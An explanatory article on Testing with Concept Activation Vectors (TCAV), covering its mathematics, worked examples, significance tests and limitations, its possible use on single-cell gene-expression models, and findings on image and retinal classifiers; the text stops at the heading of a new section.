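# Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from image classifiers to single-cell data

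## Neural networks, concepts and single-cell data

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for measuring how strongly a human concept influences the predictions of a trained neural network. The user supplies examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and gets a score for each class of interest, such as "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Researchers have since adapted it to genomic models and begun to apply it to models of gene expression in single cells. Single-cell measurements are noisy in ways that photographs are not, so they need more explanation than the small amount of machine learning that TCAV requires.

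### A small classifier

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are the layer's activations. They can serve as coordinates, so a layer of 512 neurons places every input at a point in 512-dimensional space.

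Treppner, Binder and Hess (2022), in *Interpretable generative deep learning*, describe a case that makes a convenient example. A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into RNA. Suppose that genes G1 and G3 have an effect only in cells that also express G2. A plain weighted sum of the three expression levels does not follow the activity of this pathway, but a single hidden neuron can. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the three levels, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and take a hidden layer of two neurons with invented weights:

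h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃)

With G2 off, h₁ is zero whatever the other genes do. With G2 fully on, h₁ equals x₁ + x₃. The second neuron ignores G2 altogether. An output layer then gives each class a raw score, its logit:

diseased = 2h₁ − h₂

healthy = h₂ − h₁

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A cell with all three genes on has activations (2, 2) and logits of 2 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy", so its probability of being diseased is 0.88. Switching G2 off changes the activations to (0, 2) and the logits to −2 and 2, which lowers the probability to 0.02.

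A gradient is a list of rates of change. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. To explain a trained network, we instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of a logit. The gradient of the "diseased" logit with respect to the three genes is (1, 6, 1) in the first cell and (−1, 0, −1) in the second. Its gradient with respect to the two activations is (2, −1) in both cells.

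### Linear classifiers and probes

A linear classifier computes a single weighted sum, w·h + b, and assigns an input to one group if the sum is positive and to the other if it is negative. The points where the sum is zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, so it is called the normal, and it points in the direction in which the sum increases fastest.

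In the toy network, two cells with an active pathway might have activations (1, 1) and (2, 2), and two cells without it (0, 1) and (0, 2). The line h₁ = 0.5 separates the two pairs, and its normal is (1, 0), the axis of the pathway neuron. A concept activation vector is a normal like this one. Kim and colleagues obtain it by separating the activations of a concept's examples from those of counterexamples. In a real network, the vector rarely lies along a single neuron's axis.

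Researchers had fitted linear classifiers inside networks before TCAV. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer, leaving the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell to 77% about halfway through the network and to 31% after the last block. Deeper layers cannot hold more information about an image than its pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

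Alain and Bengio trained most of their probes on the network's own classes but noted that any other labels could be used. A probe can therefore test whether a layer carries information about stripes, or anything else someone can label, but it cannot establish that the network uses this information. In a small network for handwritten digits, probes on layers with random weights, before any training, reduced the error from 8% to 2%. TCAV goes further by measuring how a class logit changes along the direction the linear classifier has found.

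### Explanations in pixels, genes and concepts

There are two broad ways to make a network interpretable. One is to build it so that its parts have a meaning from the start. *Interpretable deep learning in single-cell omics* (Wagle, Long and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such models for cells, including VEGA and expiMap, whose internal variables correspond to known groups of genes, and TOSICA, which assigns cell types using biological pathways. The other is to use a post-hoc method, such as TCAV, which explains a network after training without changing it. TCAV suits a laboratory that already has a model it wants to keep, and it lets the user define new concepts after training. The drawback is that nothing in the network's design guarantees that the explanation is faithful.

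Most post-hoc methods are forms of feature attribution, which score every input feature by its effect on a prediction. For images the result is usually a saliency map, which can be as simple as the gradient of the class logit with respect to each pixel. For cells the features are genes. Wagle and colleagues describe scDeepFeatures, which trains a small network to recognise cell types and then applies several attribution techniques to find the genes that distinguish them.

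Kim and colleagues object to saliency maps for two reasons. First, each map covers only one picture, so a user who wants to know about a whole class has to look through many maps and form an impression. Second, the user can't choose which concept a map highlights. For example, if the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, it is hard to tell how much ears matter to the class "cat".

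Genes are easier to interpret than pixels, since a gene has a name and a known function while a pixel has only a position. But an interferon response, the state a cell enters when it detects a signal protein associated with viral infection, is a joint change in many genes, much as a stripe is a pattern across many pixels. Adding up the scores of the genes involved can miss the effect of such a change, as the toy network shows. The three gene gradients sum to 8 in the first cell and to −2 in the second. G2 scores zero in the second cell, although switching it on would reverse the prediction. Attribution by deletion also gives G2 a score of zero there, because G2 is already off. In the hidden layer, more pathway activity raises the "diseased" logit at a rate of 2 in both cells. The example was built to show this difference, and the two approaches would agree in a network where the effects of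 genes simply add up.

### What single-cell data contain

Single-cell RNA sequencing (scRNA-seq) produces a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Each entry is the number of RNA molecules of that gene detected in that cell. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that public data cover over 100 million cells, with up to several tens of thousands of genes in each row.

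Most of the table is empty. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Statistics or biology*, report that zeros can make up 90% of the entries, against 10–40% when a laboratory sequences many cells together in bulk. They distinguish three causes:

- A biological zero means that the cell had no RNA from the gene at that moment.
- A technical zero arises when the RNA was there but the preparation failed to convert it into the DNA that the machine reads. In some protocols this step captures as little as 20% of the molecules.
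- A sampling zero arises when the DNA was there but too scarce for the machine to pick up.

The table does not show whether a given zero means the gene was silent or the measurement missed it. Many papers call all zeros "dropouts", but *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science* advises against this because it combines the two cases.

A cell's sequencing depth, the total number of molecules counted in it, strongly affects how many of its counts are zero. *Bayesian model selection reveals biological origins of zero inflation in single-cell transcriptomics* analyses a heart dataset in which depth ran from 746 to 17,302 molecules per cell and accounted for about 95% of the variation in the number of zeros. The standard correction divides each count by the cell's total, multiplies by a common figure such as 10,000 and takes a logarithm. This puts cells on one scale but cannot recover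 molecules that were not detected. With a multiplier of 10,000, a single detected molecule becomes 13.4 before the logarithm in the shallowest of those heart cells and 0.58 in the deepest, while a zero stays zero in both.

Cells also differ because of how and when they were processed. These differences, called batch effects, can come from a change of laboratory or sequencing technology. A study may also have a hundred thousand cells but only ten donors, the people the cells come from. Cells from one donor resemble each other for reasons that may have nothing to do with the disease under study. If all the diseased cells came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier could score well by recognising the hospital.

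Cell-type labels also have problems. Researchers usually assign them by looking at a few marker genes, and some choose more specific names than others. One study may label a cell "T cell" where another would label it "CD4-positive, alpha-beta T cell", and both would be right. Gene sets, which are named lists of genes that take part in one process or pathway, add biological knowledge from outside the data table. They are the closest thing in this field to a ready-made vocabulary of concepts.

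### Models of cells

A cell-type classifier takes one row of the table and returns a probability for each type. In *scTab*, Fischer, Fischer and colleagues (2024) trained one on a collection of 22.2 million cells from 5,052 donors, with 164 types. They tested it on donors held out from training, because a random split of cells would have put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. It reached a macro F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and every cell type counts equally. Their best linear model scored modestly lower, at 0.78, so a weighted sum of genes can capture much of what identifies a cell type.

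A single-cell foundation model starts from a more general task. Its developers train it on millions of unlabelled cells, mostly by hiding some genes and having it predict them from the rest, and then reuse it for other purposes. The model is usually a transformer, the architecture used in language models, with genes in place of words. Each gene becomes a token, a unit of input with its own list of numbers, and every layer updates that list based on the other genes in the cell. *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) reports that one token per gene is still the norm and proposes letting genes that are expressed together share a token. In a test of cell-type annotation, that design matched the best one-gene-per-token model with half as many tokens.

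Work on interpretability often uses two models, which encode expression differently. Cui, Wang and colleagues trained the first, scGPT, on 33 million human cells (*scGPT*, 2023). Each of its tokens combines a gene's identity with a bin number for its expression. Within each cell, the software sorts the non-zero counts into bins that hold equal shares of the expressed genes, so a gene in the top bin is always among the most highly expressed in that cell. Later papers describe this encoding in different ways. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) groups scGPT with models that encode expression as continuous vectors, perhaps because a further layer turns the bin number into a vector.

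Geneformer receives an ordered list of genes, without their expression values. In *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology*, Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues (2023) divide each gene's expression by its typical non-zero level across their collection of about 30 million cells, then rank the genes within each cell. Suppose a cell has 50 molecules of a housekeeping gene whose typical level is 50, and 4 molecules of a regulatory gene whose typical level is 1. The scaled values are 1 and 4, so Geneformer lists the regulatory gene first, whereas the housekeeping gene has the higher value in scGPT's input. Theodoris and colleagues acknowledge that ranking discards the precise measurements, but argue that it may also discard some technical distortion.

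Both models output embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a gene in its context or the cell as a whole. For the whole cell, scGPT uses a special token at the start of the input, while Geneformer averages over the genes. The lists are long. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an 18-layer version of Geneformer with 1,152 activations per gene and a 12-layer version of scGPT with 512. Neither model has a logit for "diseased cell" after this first stage. To get a class score that a concept can influence, researchers have to add a classifier and train it on labelled cells, a step known as fine-tuning.

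Embeddings can also carry batch effects as well as biology. Theodoris and colleagues reported that Geneformer's embeddings were robust to sequencing platform and to differences between patients. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, tested both models without fine-tuning on five datasets and found otherwise. On pancreas cells from five sources, batch was the main structure in both sets of embeddings, and in every dataset it explained more of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data. The later test is independent and broader, so batch is likely to be one of the easiest directions to find in these embeddings.

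TCAV can test whether stripes matter to an image classifier's prediction of "zebra". The user defines stripes with a few dozen striped pictures and some random ones. For a cell classifier, TCAV can test whether an interferon response matters to the prediction of "diseased cell", with interferon-treated cells in place of the striped pictures and untreated cells in place of the random ones. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows stripes, but with treated cells an analyst also has to rule out differences from the untreated ones in sequencing depth, batch or donor.

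## How TCAV measures a concept's influence

Kim and colleagues compute a TCAV score in six steps:

1. Choose a concept set, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of counterexamples, such as random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer, l.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of the concept set from those of the counterexamples.
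4. Take the normal to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
5. For each input x in the class, compute the conceptual sensitivity S(x), the rate at which the class logit changes as the activation of x moves along v.
6. Report the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is above zero. This share is the TCAV score.

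### Finding the direction

The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and its examples need not come from the training data. For some tests, Kim and colleagues collected 30 images per concept with a search engine. Concept examples are usually scarce, whereas random counterexamples are available in almost any number. Broden, a widely used collection of annotated images, has an average of about 50 examples per concept, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025).

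A layer often has far more dimensions than there are examples. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose layers keep a grid of positions with a list of activations at each one. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into a single list. If a layer has 512 activations at each position of a 14 × 14 grid, each image becomes a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. In so large a space, a hyperplane can separate almost any two sets of 50 points, whether or not they differ in a meaningful way. A perfect fit to the examples is no evidence that the layer encodes the concept, so accuracy has to be measured on examples that were not used to fit the hyperplane. Kim and colleagues use a test set one third the size of the training set. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Explainability* that accuracy is usually 80–95%, and in their own experiments they concentrate on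 CAVs that reach at least 90% on held-out images.

The original code fits a linear support vector machine by default, which penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability, is a common alternative. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector divided by its length. If the weights are (4, 3), the length is 5 and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). TCAV discards the intercept, the constant that the classifier adds to the weighted sum.

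Dividing a sensitivity by the length of the CAV doesn't change its sign, so it doesn't affect the TCAV score. It does make the sizes of sensitivities comparable across concepts at the same layer, because each is then a change per unit of distance. Comparing sizes across layers is harder, because one unit may be a large step in a layer with small activations and a tiny step in a layer with large ones. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a study of networks that grade second-language speech, addresses this by scaling each direction by the average length of the layer's activation vectors.

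### Measuring the logit's response

Cut the network in two at layer l. The earlier part, f, turns an input x into an activation f(x). The later part, h, turns an activation into the logit of the class. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity as a directional derivative, the rate of change of h in one chosen direction:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε

The fraction is the change in the logit after a step of length ε along the CAV, divided by the length of the step. There is no need to take any steps, however. Write a for the activation f(x), and let the layer have m activations. When h is smooth, a small step changes it by the sum of the changes due to each coordinate, plus a remainder r(ε) that shrinks faster than ε:

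h(a + εv) = h(a) + ε(v₁ ∂h/∂a₁ + … + vₘ ∂h/∂aₘ) + r(ε)

Subtract h(a) from both sides and divide by ε. The right-hand side becomes the bracket plus r(ε)/ε, and r(ε)/ε vanishes as ε goes to zero. The bracket multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of v and adds up the products, which is a dot product:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This form takes little computation because the gradient depends on the input, the class and the layer but not on the concept. Once an analyst has the gradients for a thousand zebra photographs, each further concept requires only a thousand dot products. A network built from rectified linear units is not smooth everywhere, since each unit has a kink at zero. However, *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the gradient exist for almost all inputs, and an input rarely lands exactly on a kink.

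The sign of S(x) depends on the angle between the CAV and the gradient, as Li explains in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*. The gradient points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. If the CAV is within 90 degrees of the gradient, a small step along the CAV raises the logit, so the sensitivity is positive. At larger angles, the step lowers the logit and the sensitivity is negative.

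The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = (inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs in the class)

An input's label determines its class here, so the count includes inputs that the network misclassifies. A score near 1 means moving towards the concept raises the class logit for nearly every input, and a score near 0 usually means it lowers the logit. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a score near 0.5 as meaning the concept has no consistent effect.

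### A worked example

Take a layer with two activations and a class logit of

h(a₁, a₂) = a₁(a₂ − 1)

The effect of each activation on this logit depends on the value of the other. Let the CAV be (0.8, 0.6), from the classifier with weights (4, 3). After a step of length ε along the CAV, the logit has changed by

(a₁ + 0.8ε)(a₂ + 0.6ε − 1) − a₁(a₂ − 1) = ε[0.8(a₂ − 1) + 0.6a₁] + 0.48ε²

Dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero removes the last term and leaves S = 0.8(a₂ − 1) + 0.6a₁. The dot product gives the same result, since the gradient of h is (a₂ − 1, a₁). Suppose the class has five inputs:

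| Activation | Logit | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | (−0.5, 0) | −0.4 |
| (2, 0) | −2 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | −0.4 | (−0.8, 0.5) | −0.34 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0.6 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. The mean of all five is 1.66 / 5 = 0.332. The input at (2, 0) has a positive sensitivity even though its logit is the lowest, because sensitivity measures how the logit would change, not how high it is.

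### What the sign leaves out

The gradient is 8 degrees from the CAV at (1, 2) and 80 degrees from it at (2, 0). The two inputs count equally towards the score, although the sensitivity of one is more than three times that of the other.

Suppose the input at (1, 2) were at (1, 0.3) instead. Its sensitivity would fall from 1.4 to 0.04 and the mean sensitivity from 0.332 to 0.06, but the TCAV score would stay at 0.6. Moving the input slightly further, to (1, 0.2), would lower its sensitivity to −0.04 and the mean only to 0.044, but the score would drop to 0.4. A large change in sensitivity can therefore leave the score unchanged, while a small change across zero can alter it substantially.

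In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score for the class "golf ball" even if dimples contributed far more to the prediction. Schnoor and colleagues point out that TCAV also counts a zero sensitivity the same way as a negative one. A concept that has no effect on the logit therefore gets a score of 0, and so does a concept that lowers the logit for every input. A score of 0.5 is similarly ambiguous, because it can come from small sensitivities on either side of zero, or from a concept that strongly raises the logit for half of the class and strongly lowers it for the other half.

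Kim and colleagues chose the sign because it makes sensitivities easy to interpret across a whole class, but they noted that one could use the magnitude instead, as some later users have done. In *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, gives two versions of the score. One is the share of sensitivities that are positive, and the other is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. For the five inputs in the table, this magnitude score is 2.4 / 3.14, or 0.76. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of how concepts affect the output of language models, drops the count and uses the raw sensitivity. Because its reference effects are differences between probabilities, it also applies the tanh function to the sensitivity, which keeps the value between −1 and 1.

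When sensitivities are averaged by magnitude, the mean can reflect one unusual input more than the class as a whole. In the example, the input at (1, 2) contributes 1.4 of the total of 1.66, and the mean of the other four is only 0.065. A count is less affected by such an input because each input can change it by at most one. An analyst can avoid choosing between the mean and the count by reporting the TCAV score along with the distribution of sensitivities.

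Neither summary measures the effect of a step of noticeable size. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) objects that TCAV makes a linear approximation twice, once when it represents the concept as a direction and again when it replaces the later layers with their gradient. The paper proposes RCAV, which keeps the direction but moves the activation a finite distance along it and compares the outputs. In the worked example, a step of length 1 changes each input's logit by its sensitivity plus 0.48. The two inputs with negative sensitivities, −0.4 and −0.34, have logit increases of 0.08 and 0.14, so the logit rises for all five inputs. A score based on that step would be 1, compared with 0.6 for the gradient-based score. However, someone has to choose the step length, and a long step may lead to activations that no real input produces.

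### When the rest of the network is linear

The sensitivities in the table differ only because the gradient of h changes from point to point. Many classifiers have a layer where the gradient is constant. In the small cell classifier with a pathway neuron, for example, the gradient of the "diseased" logit is (2, −1) in every cell. A CAV along the pathway neuron's axis, (1, 0), therefore gives "diseased" a TCAV score of 1. The gradient of the "healthy" logit is (−1, 1), so every sensitivity is −1 and the score is 0.

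The same holds for any logit of the form h(a) = u·a + c, where u is the list of class weights and c a constant. The gradient is u at every point, so

S(x) = u · v

for every input x. One CAV can then score only 1, if u·v is positive, or 0, if it is negative or exactly zero. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, state this as a theorem and note that it applies to widely used image classifiers such as ResNet, Inception and DenseNet. These networks average their last grid of activations over all positions and pass the result to a linear output layer. Averaging is itself a linear operation, so the theorem also covers the grid before the averaging.

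Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers, including the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because they argue that TCAV depends on sensitivities that vary between inputs. Aslam and colleagues use such a layer to save computation. They replace the gradient calculation for every input with a single dot product, then use the result to approximate the scores of the few layers before it. Both positions are reasonable. The sign of u·v correctly describes how the logit responds at that layer, but the response is the same for every input, so the score gives no information about differences between inputs.

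At a linear output layer, TCAV can give only 0 or 1 for each CAV. Users can still see a score of 0.7 because they normally average over several CAVs fitted with different counterexamples. That score means that 70% of the CAVs had a positive dot product with the class weights, not that 70% of the inputs responded to the concept. The same applies to single-cell foundation models if researchers put one linear layer on top of a model's cell embedding to predict disease and run TCAV at the embedding.

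In the small cell classifier, a step along a CAV can also raise a class's logit while lowering its probability. A CAV of about (0.5, 0.87) has a sensitivity of 0.13 for "diseased" and 0.37 for "healthy", so both classes get a TCAV score of 1. But the probability of "diseased" falls, because with two classes the softmax function depends on the difference between their logits, and the "healthy" logit rises more. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes TCAV with the predicted probability in place of the logit, which would give "diseased" a score of 0. With three or more classes, a step along a CAV can raise a class's probability for some inputs and lower it for others, even when all the logits are linear. Anyone comparing TCAV scores from different software should check whether each program differentiates the logit or the probability.

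### The original significance test

Any two sets of examples yield a CAV, even two sets of random photographs. Kim and colleagues call a CAV from random photographs meaningless and propose a test to guard against it. The analyst keeps the concept set, draws a new set of random counterexamples, refits the classifier and recomputes the TCAV score, typically 500 times. If the concept is meaningful, the scores should be consistent across runs.

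A two-sided t-test then compares the scores with 0.5. For n scores with mean T and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = (T − 0.5) / (s / √n)

The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary across repeats of the whole procedure. A large t in either direction gives a small p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true mean were 0.5. The test is two-sided because a concept that reliably lowers the logit is as interesting as one that raises it. If 500 refits give a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.0045 and t is about 22. A mean of 0.52 with the same standard deviation gives a t of about 4.5. Both pass easily, so passing shows that the score differs consistently from 0.5, but the difference may be small.

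Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of hypotheses, m, because each additional test is another chance of a false positive. They set m to 2, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. Li sets m to the number of concepts tested, so with ten concepts, each would need a p-value below 0.005.

The neutral score is 0.5 because of a symmetry in random CAVs, which separate one random set from another. Swapping the labels of the two sets reverses the CAV's direction and changes the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Both labellings are equally likely, so the scores of random CAVs average 0.5. This assumes that no sensitivity is exactly zero. An input with a zero gradient counts as not positive under both labellings, so if a fifth of the class had zero gradients, the average would be 0.4.

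Later versions of the test measure the neutral value instead of assuming it. Li recommends at least 10 random sets and compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 CAVs per concept, make the same comparison with a t-test that allows for unequal variances, and require a p-value below 0.01. The average score of their random CAVs was often very close to 0.5, as expected from the symmetry.

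### Comparing two related concepts

Random photographs are convenient counterexamples but crude ones, because a classifier that separates pictures of brown hair from random pictures can succeed by detecting hair of any colour. Kim and colleagues observed that the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, so the two directions overlap.

Kim and colleagues therefore introduced relative CAVs. The analyst fits the classifier to two concept sets, C and D, with no random examples, and the resulting vector points from D towards C. Features common to both sets don't help separate them, so the vector mainly captures how the sets differ. The method also works with more than two concepts. For stripes, they suggest using pictures of dots and meshes together as the counterexamples. Many of their results on real networks, including those for stripes and zebras,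 come from relative CAVs.

Swapping C and D reverses the vector, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are zero. Captum's sample output shows such a pair, 0.58 and 0.42.

A high relative score for C means that the class logit rises as an activation becomes more like C and less like D. The score doesn't show whether C raises the logit or D lowers it. A low score is equally ambiguous. Suppose the later part of the network is linear, and moving from the average random picture to the average picture of brown hair raises a logit by 2, while moving to the average picture of black hair raises it by 3. Moving from black hair to brown hair then changes the logit by 2 − 3 = −1. If the relative CAV follows the line between the two averages, brown hair scores 0, although it raises the logit compared with random pictures. Relative CAVs are useful for finding which of several related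 concepts favours a class more, but an analyst also needs an ordinary CAV to learn whether a concept favours the class at all.

### Readable, influential and present

A linear classifier may be able to detect a concept from a layer's activations, the class logit may be sensitive to the concept, and inputs from the class may contain it. Any of these can be true without the others.

According to Schnoor and colleagues, the linear classifier's accuracy on held-out examples shows whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivities show whether the network uses it for a prediction. As with any probe, high accuracy alone is weak evidence of use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment with synthetic data in which probes recovered a property of the input from the trained network considerably more often than chance, even though the property was pure noise, unrelated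 to the task.

Low accuracy is also inconclusive. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a failed linear probe may only mean that the information is not in a form that a linear classifier can recover. The survey cites a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Low accuracy is still a reason to stop a TCAV analysis, because the software will compute sensitivities along whatever direction the classifier returns, and that direction may not represent the concept.

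The sensitivity S(x) is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation is pushed slightly along v. Sensitivities are stronger evidence than accuracy because they come from the part of the network that produces the prediction. However, the push takes place inside the network. TCAV does not test whether painting stripes on a horse in a photograph would move the activation along v, which depends on the earlier layers.

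One can measure how often a concept is present in a class by counting the inputs whose activations lie on the concept's side of the boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a similar score, called TCAR. They replace the direction with a region of activation space where concept examples predominate, and report the share of the class's inputs that fall inside it. Their region can have a curved boundary, but a flat one is enough to show how such a score differs from TCAV. Suppose the classifier behind the worked example is 4a₁ + 3a₂ − 7.5. It is positive at (1, 2) and (2, 0) and negative at the other three activations, so the concept is present in 40% of the class, while the TCAV score is 0.6. The input at (1, 1) lies outside the region, so the concept is absent there, but its sensitivity is 0.6, so adding some of the concept would raise the logit. If the intercept were −2, four of the five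 inputs would lie inside the region and presence would rise to 80%, but the TCAV score would stay at 0.6 because the sensitivity does not depend on the intercept.

The same distinctions apply to a classifier of diseased cells. Every diseased cell in a dataset might show an interferon response, and a linear classifier might detect that response without error, but if the "diseased" logit depends entirely on other genes, the sensitivities along the response's CAV would be close to zero. A positive sensitivity in a cell with no interferon response means only that the logit would rise if the cell's activation moved towards those of interferon-treated cells, so it is not evidence that the cell was exposed to interferon.

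## What TCAV found in image and medical models

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used at the time. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, using example images from annotated collections or a search engine. Many results agreed with common sense. Red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". These scores came from relative CAVs, which compared, for example, stripes with other textures such as dots. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, dots also scored high for "zebra", but the CAVs from that layer failed the significance test. Stripes always scored highest among the CAVs that passed.

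Other researchers had earlier generated a picture that strongly activates a dumbbell neuron, and it showed an arm holding the weight. When Kim and colleagues used TCAV to compare arms with other concepts, using 30 pictures of each, arms scored highest for "dumbbell", which supported the earlier observation. The network had presumably learned from photographs of people lifting dumbbells.

Nobody had trained either network to recognise gender or race, but both concepts affected predictions. Earlier work had linked the class "ping-pong ball" to people of one race, and Kim and colleagues confirmed the link with TCAV scores. They also found the concept "female" highly relevant to "apron". These scores show associations inside the network, but finding out whether it makes more mistakes on men in aprons would require testing it on labelled photographs of them.

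The accuracy of the linear classifiers showed roughly where in the network each concept could be detected. Colours were easy to detect in every layer, while objects and people became easier to detect in later ones. Concepts also influenced predictions at different depths, with texture already affecting "zebra" in earlier layers and race affecting "ping-pong ball" more strongly closer to the output.

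Kim and colleagues also used two checks to see what the CAVs represented. First, they sorted new pictures by the angle between each picture's activation and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits in the example photographs. This shows that a CAV can pick up whatever its examples have in common. Second, they started from a random image and repeatedly adjusted it to push its activation along a CAV. With the CAVs for knitted fabric, corgis and huskies, the results resembled the concept. Both checks need someone to look at the pictures.

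In a small experiment in the paper's appendix, Kim and colleagues altered images of random noise and non-zebra photographs so that the network classified them as zebras, with 100% and 99% confidence. The TCAV scores of these images were distributed differently from those of real zebras, so unusual scores might help detect manipulated inputs. They added that this may not be enough to build a defence on.

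### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows how much GoogLeNet relies on stripes, so its score can't be checked against a right answer. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset that let them control what a network could learn. It contained pictures from three classes, "zebra", "cab" and "cucumber", each with a word written on it. They trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab", so a network could classify it from the caption alone. With 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the right caption in 30% of the pictures, and with 100% noise the captions were useless for classification.

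They then tested each network on pictures without captions. The more a network relied on captions instead of the pictures, the worse it should do. For TCAV, they made an image concept from each class's pictures, and a caption concept from captioned pictures with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

For cabs, the networks recognised caption-free pictures well at every noise level, and the image concept always had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, both accuracy on caption-free pictures and the image concept's score rose with the noise level. The scores therefore reflected differences between classes as well as between networks. Kim and colleagues describe the match between scores and accuracy as close, but they give no numerical measure of it and report it only for these two classes.

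This is the paper's best evidence that TCAV scores are faithful to the network, although the ground truth is approximate. Accuracy without captions measures what a network can do with only the picture. A network could recognise cabs well from the picture and still give more weight to the caption when there is one. Printed words are also unusually easy to isolate as a concept, since they look nothing like the rest of the image and an experimenter can add or remove them at will.

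### Saliency maps and human readers

Kim and colleagues then tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two saliency methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and also rated their own confidence.

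Workers using the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or rated the wrong concept higher. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one technique led workers to the right answer, the other did not.

Kim and colleagues did not run the same human test on TCAV. They compared its scores with the caption-free accuracy themselves. The workers would probably have done well if they only had to pick the higher of two scores. It is less certain that they would have understood the scores, because a TCAV score of 0.9 is easy to misread as meaning that the concept accounts for 90% of the prediction. The experiment shows that two kinds of saliency map misled lay readers on this question, but it doesn't measure how much TCAV would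 have helped them.

### Retinal photographs

The same paper contains the first medical application of TCAV, to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the back of the eye. The model grades this condition, which can cause blindness, on a five-level scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). Doctors grade it by signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

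At level 4, the scores agreed with medical practice, as they were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. At level 1, they agreed only partly, because a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also scored relatively high. The model often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and the doctor said she would like to tell it to give this sign less weight at level 1.

However, the score does not fully explain the error because it covers only the level 1 logit. An analyst would also need to know how strongly the sign affects level 2. Kim and colleagues did not test whether changing the model would remove the errors.

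### Tissue and skin

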